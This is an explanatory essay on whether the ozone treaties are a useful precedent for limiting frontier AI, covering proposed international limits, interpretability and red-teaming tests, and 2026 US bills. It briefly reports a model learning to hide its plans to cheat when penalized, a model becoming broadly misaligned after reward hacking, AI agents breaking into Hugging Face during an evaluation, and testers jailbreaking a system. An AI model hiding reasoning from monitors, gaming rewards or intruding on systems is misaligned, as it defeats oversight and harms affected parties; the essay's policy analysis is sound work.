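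Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looks for tests that governments could use to decide when to relax a limit on computing. One, based on interpretability, would require researchers to explain a capable model's outputs completely using a list of its "features", the concepts it computes with. Finke notes that nobody has agreed on a precise version of this test.

Another possible test is whether people can deliberately make a model misbehave. In one experiment that Finke describes, testers with good incentives spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output. Many succeeded on some of the ten test cases, but none succeeded on all ten. When the researchers opened the challenge to anyone, several people beat all ten within five days. The result depended heavily on who was trying, unlike a chemical's ozone depletion potential, which is the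 same no matter who measures it.

Developers would also have a strong interest in passing any such test. When OpenAI researchers penalized a model for writing down its plans to cheat, the model learned to hide them. A model trained until an interpretability tool stopped finding signs of deception could likewise learn to hide its deception, so whoever set the test would have to keep developers from training against it.

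Interpretability results also differ from ozone measurements as evidence. Farman and colleagues measured the damage itself, while a researcher who finds signs of deception inside a model has found a possible cause of harm, more like the 1974 hypothesis about CFCs. The later aircraft measurements were persuasive because they showed chlorine monoxide in the same air that had lost its ozone. A comparable AI finding would be an internal pattern that was present when agents broke into a company's computers and absent when they behaved well. The evidence would be even stronger if removing the pattern stopped the break-ins.

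Independent scientists could measure the ozone layer without DuPont's permission, but independent AI researchers usually need a company's permission to examine the internal workings of its best model. Chatham House warns that private companies hold most of the information about what their systems can do and how they fail. Public evidence about misalignment therefore depends partly on what developers are willing to publish.

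Findings about one model may not apply to another. Chlorine reacts with ozone the same way everywhere, but Claude became broadly misaligned after learning to cheat, while Kimi K2.5 showed almost no such effect. A company could reasonably respond to a worrying result by saying that its model is different or has since been retrained. To justify phasing out a training method, researchers would need to find the same fault in several developers' models and trace it to that method.

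A freeze would require less evidence than a phase-out, because nobody would have to replace anything right away. DuPont supported a ceiling on emissions in 1986 while arguing that current levels did no measurable harm. For AI, evidence that a fault gets worse as developers scale up a method could justify holding the method at its present scale, even if nobody knew how to fix the fault.

Finke proposes a version of this that reverses the order of the ozone agreements. Governments first promised to study ozone depletion, in the Vienna Convention of 1985, and accepted binding limits only later, in the Montreal Protocol. Finke thinks AI is moving too fast for that, so governments should impose limits first and use the time to work out when to relax them. A new organization would have five years to propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they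 could extend the limits for two years or let them end. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could leave on four months' notice, compared with 12 months in MIRI's draft.

The expiry date makes Finke's version easier to accept than MIRI's, but companies could prepare large training runs for the day the limits end. None of the eight sets of agreements Finke reviewed, including the ozone treaties, includes conditions for ending it once it has achieved its purpose.

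Understanding the cause of a problem can also help researchers find a fix. The chemistry of chlorine pointed towards HCFCs and HFCs, and Anthropic's explanation of why cheating leads to wider misalignment pointed towards inoculation prompting. More serious faults may be harder to fix.

### The ozone precedent in the AI debate

People who write about AI disagree over whether the ozone treaty is a useful precedent, and many of them exaggerate how easy it was to replace CFCs. In 2024 Tom Dlal praised the treaty on the Effective Altruism Forum. A commenter replied that ozone was a poor guide to AI because it was "an exceptionally easy problem to solve", with few factories and very easy substitution. The commenter was right that CFC production was concentrated but wrong about substitution, at least for refrigerators and cars. Another reply was that AI is concentrated too, and that someone could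 pause the handful of leading laboratories, all in one country, for a while. But Finke puts China only about seven months behind the United States.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists "identifiable alternative technologies" among the conditions for the Montreal Protocol's success, along with scientific consensus and help for poorer countries. "Identifiable" fairly describes HFC-134a in 1987. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also warns that, compared with CFCs, AI moves faster, involves more kinds of organization and affects competition more immediately.

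Solomon says the CFC companies did not have replacements ready, but knowing that other options existed "made it something they could think about". Solomon doubts that AI companies will think the same way, because CFCs were not a big source of profit and AI could be. Solomon also thinks people acted on ozone because the danger was personal, they could perceive it, and practical solutions existed. A pattern inside a model is neither personal nor easy to perceive, so interpretability findings probably wouldn't move the public without visible incidents as well.

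Josephine Schwab, who works on climate governance, draws a more hopeful lesson in *Governing the Unprecedented*, an essay comparing AI with climate policy. Schwab sees the Montreal Protocol as evidence that early precaution can prevent the worst outcomes even under deep uncertainty. Schwab argues that people who work on climate have decades of experience with this kind of problem, including how early decisions become hard to reverse, and that AI researchers rarely use it. Schwab also writes that governments negotiated the treaty within two years once scientists had accepted the evidence. That is roughly right counting from the discovery of the ozone hole, but the treaty came 13 years after Rowland and Molina's warning. If AI is moving as fast as Schwab believes, there may not be time for a delay like that.

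Enthusiasm for the precedent can also lead to mistakes. Twenty-four nations and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and the others joined over the following decades. But Center for Humane Technology's *The Crisis That United Humanity* (2025), the official page for Solomon's interview, states that representatives of all 198 UN member nations signed it two years after the discovery of the ozone hole. The accurate history is more encouraging, because an AI agreement could likewise start with a few countries.

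American officials had a full draft of the HFC amendment to the treaty years before governments were ready to accept it in Kigali. Wilkinson and colleagues take from this that governments should draft AI agreements early, so that they do not have to start from nothing in a crisis. MIRI's draft could serve that purpose even if no government would sign it today.

Scher mentions the Montreal Protocol to show that governments have restricted dangerous technologies before, but most of the precedents in MIRI's draft come from arms control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that other scholars have also looked to nuclear agreements and to international bodies for aviation, climate science and particle physics.

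Unlike the ozone case, arms control gives an example of countries limiting a technology without a replacement, which counts against the pessimist's view. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each limited their missile defences in exchange for limits on the other's. If AI companies and governments mainly fear being overtaken, a similar promise from their rivals might matter more to them than a substitute. But neither country had customers who depended on missile defences, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

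### Bills in Congress

Several American bills proposed in 2026 would block or ban AI systems even if there were no other way to build them. None had become law by early December.

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the earliest of these bills, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), on 25 March. It would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI's dangers. It would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable laws, according to *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*, a forum summary. This resembles the ozone treaty's ban on trading CFCs with countries that had not joined.

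In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

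Sanders and Casar's official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include systems that match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". That definition could cover products already on sale. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released Astra, which the company's president said might qualify as artificial general intelligence.

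The sponsors based their case mainly on incidents, such as OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, and on the companies' own promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, quotes earlier commitments by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if their safeguards fell short. Three senators tried much the same approach with DuPont in 1988, and the company refused until the Ozone Trends Panel reported.

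Three other proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

| Proposal | Main restriction | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | No new data centres until Congress passes a safety law | Sent to a Senate committee in March |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Permanent ban on superintelligence, and a pause until a regulator has rules | Announced in September |
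| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Newly proposed |
| SAFE AI Act | Government can block models and limit how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Government can block models, but the bill sets no binding safety standards | Proposed |

The FRONTIER Act became stronger during the year. The July version relied on transparency, independent audits and incident reports, and aimed to prevent differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised version would let the government block a model and leave stronger state laws in place.

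Congress had been slow to vote even on milder measures. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills got through committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Bills not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

The proposals also differ in how much of the danger they would address. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would apply at release, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they could see such problems earlier. It is also the only one of the three December proposals that would let the government limit the pace of development, though most of its measures would not start for 18 months.
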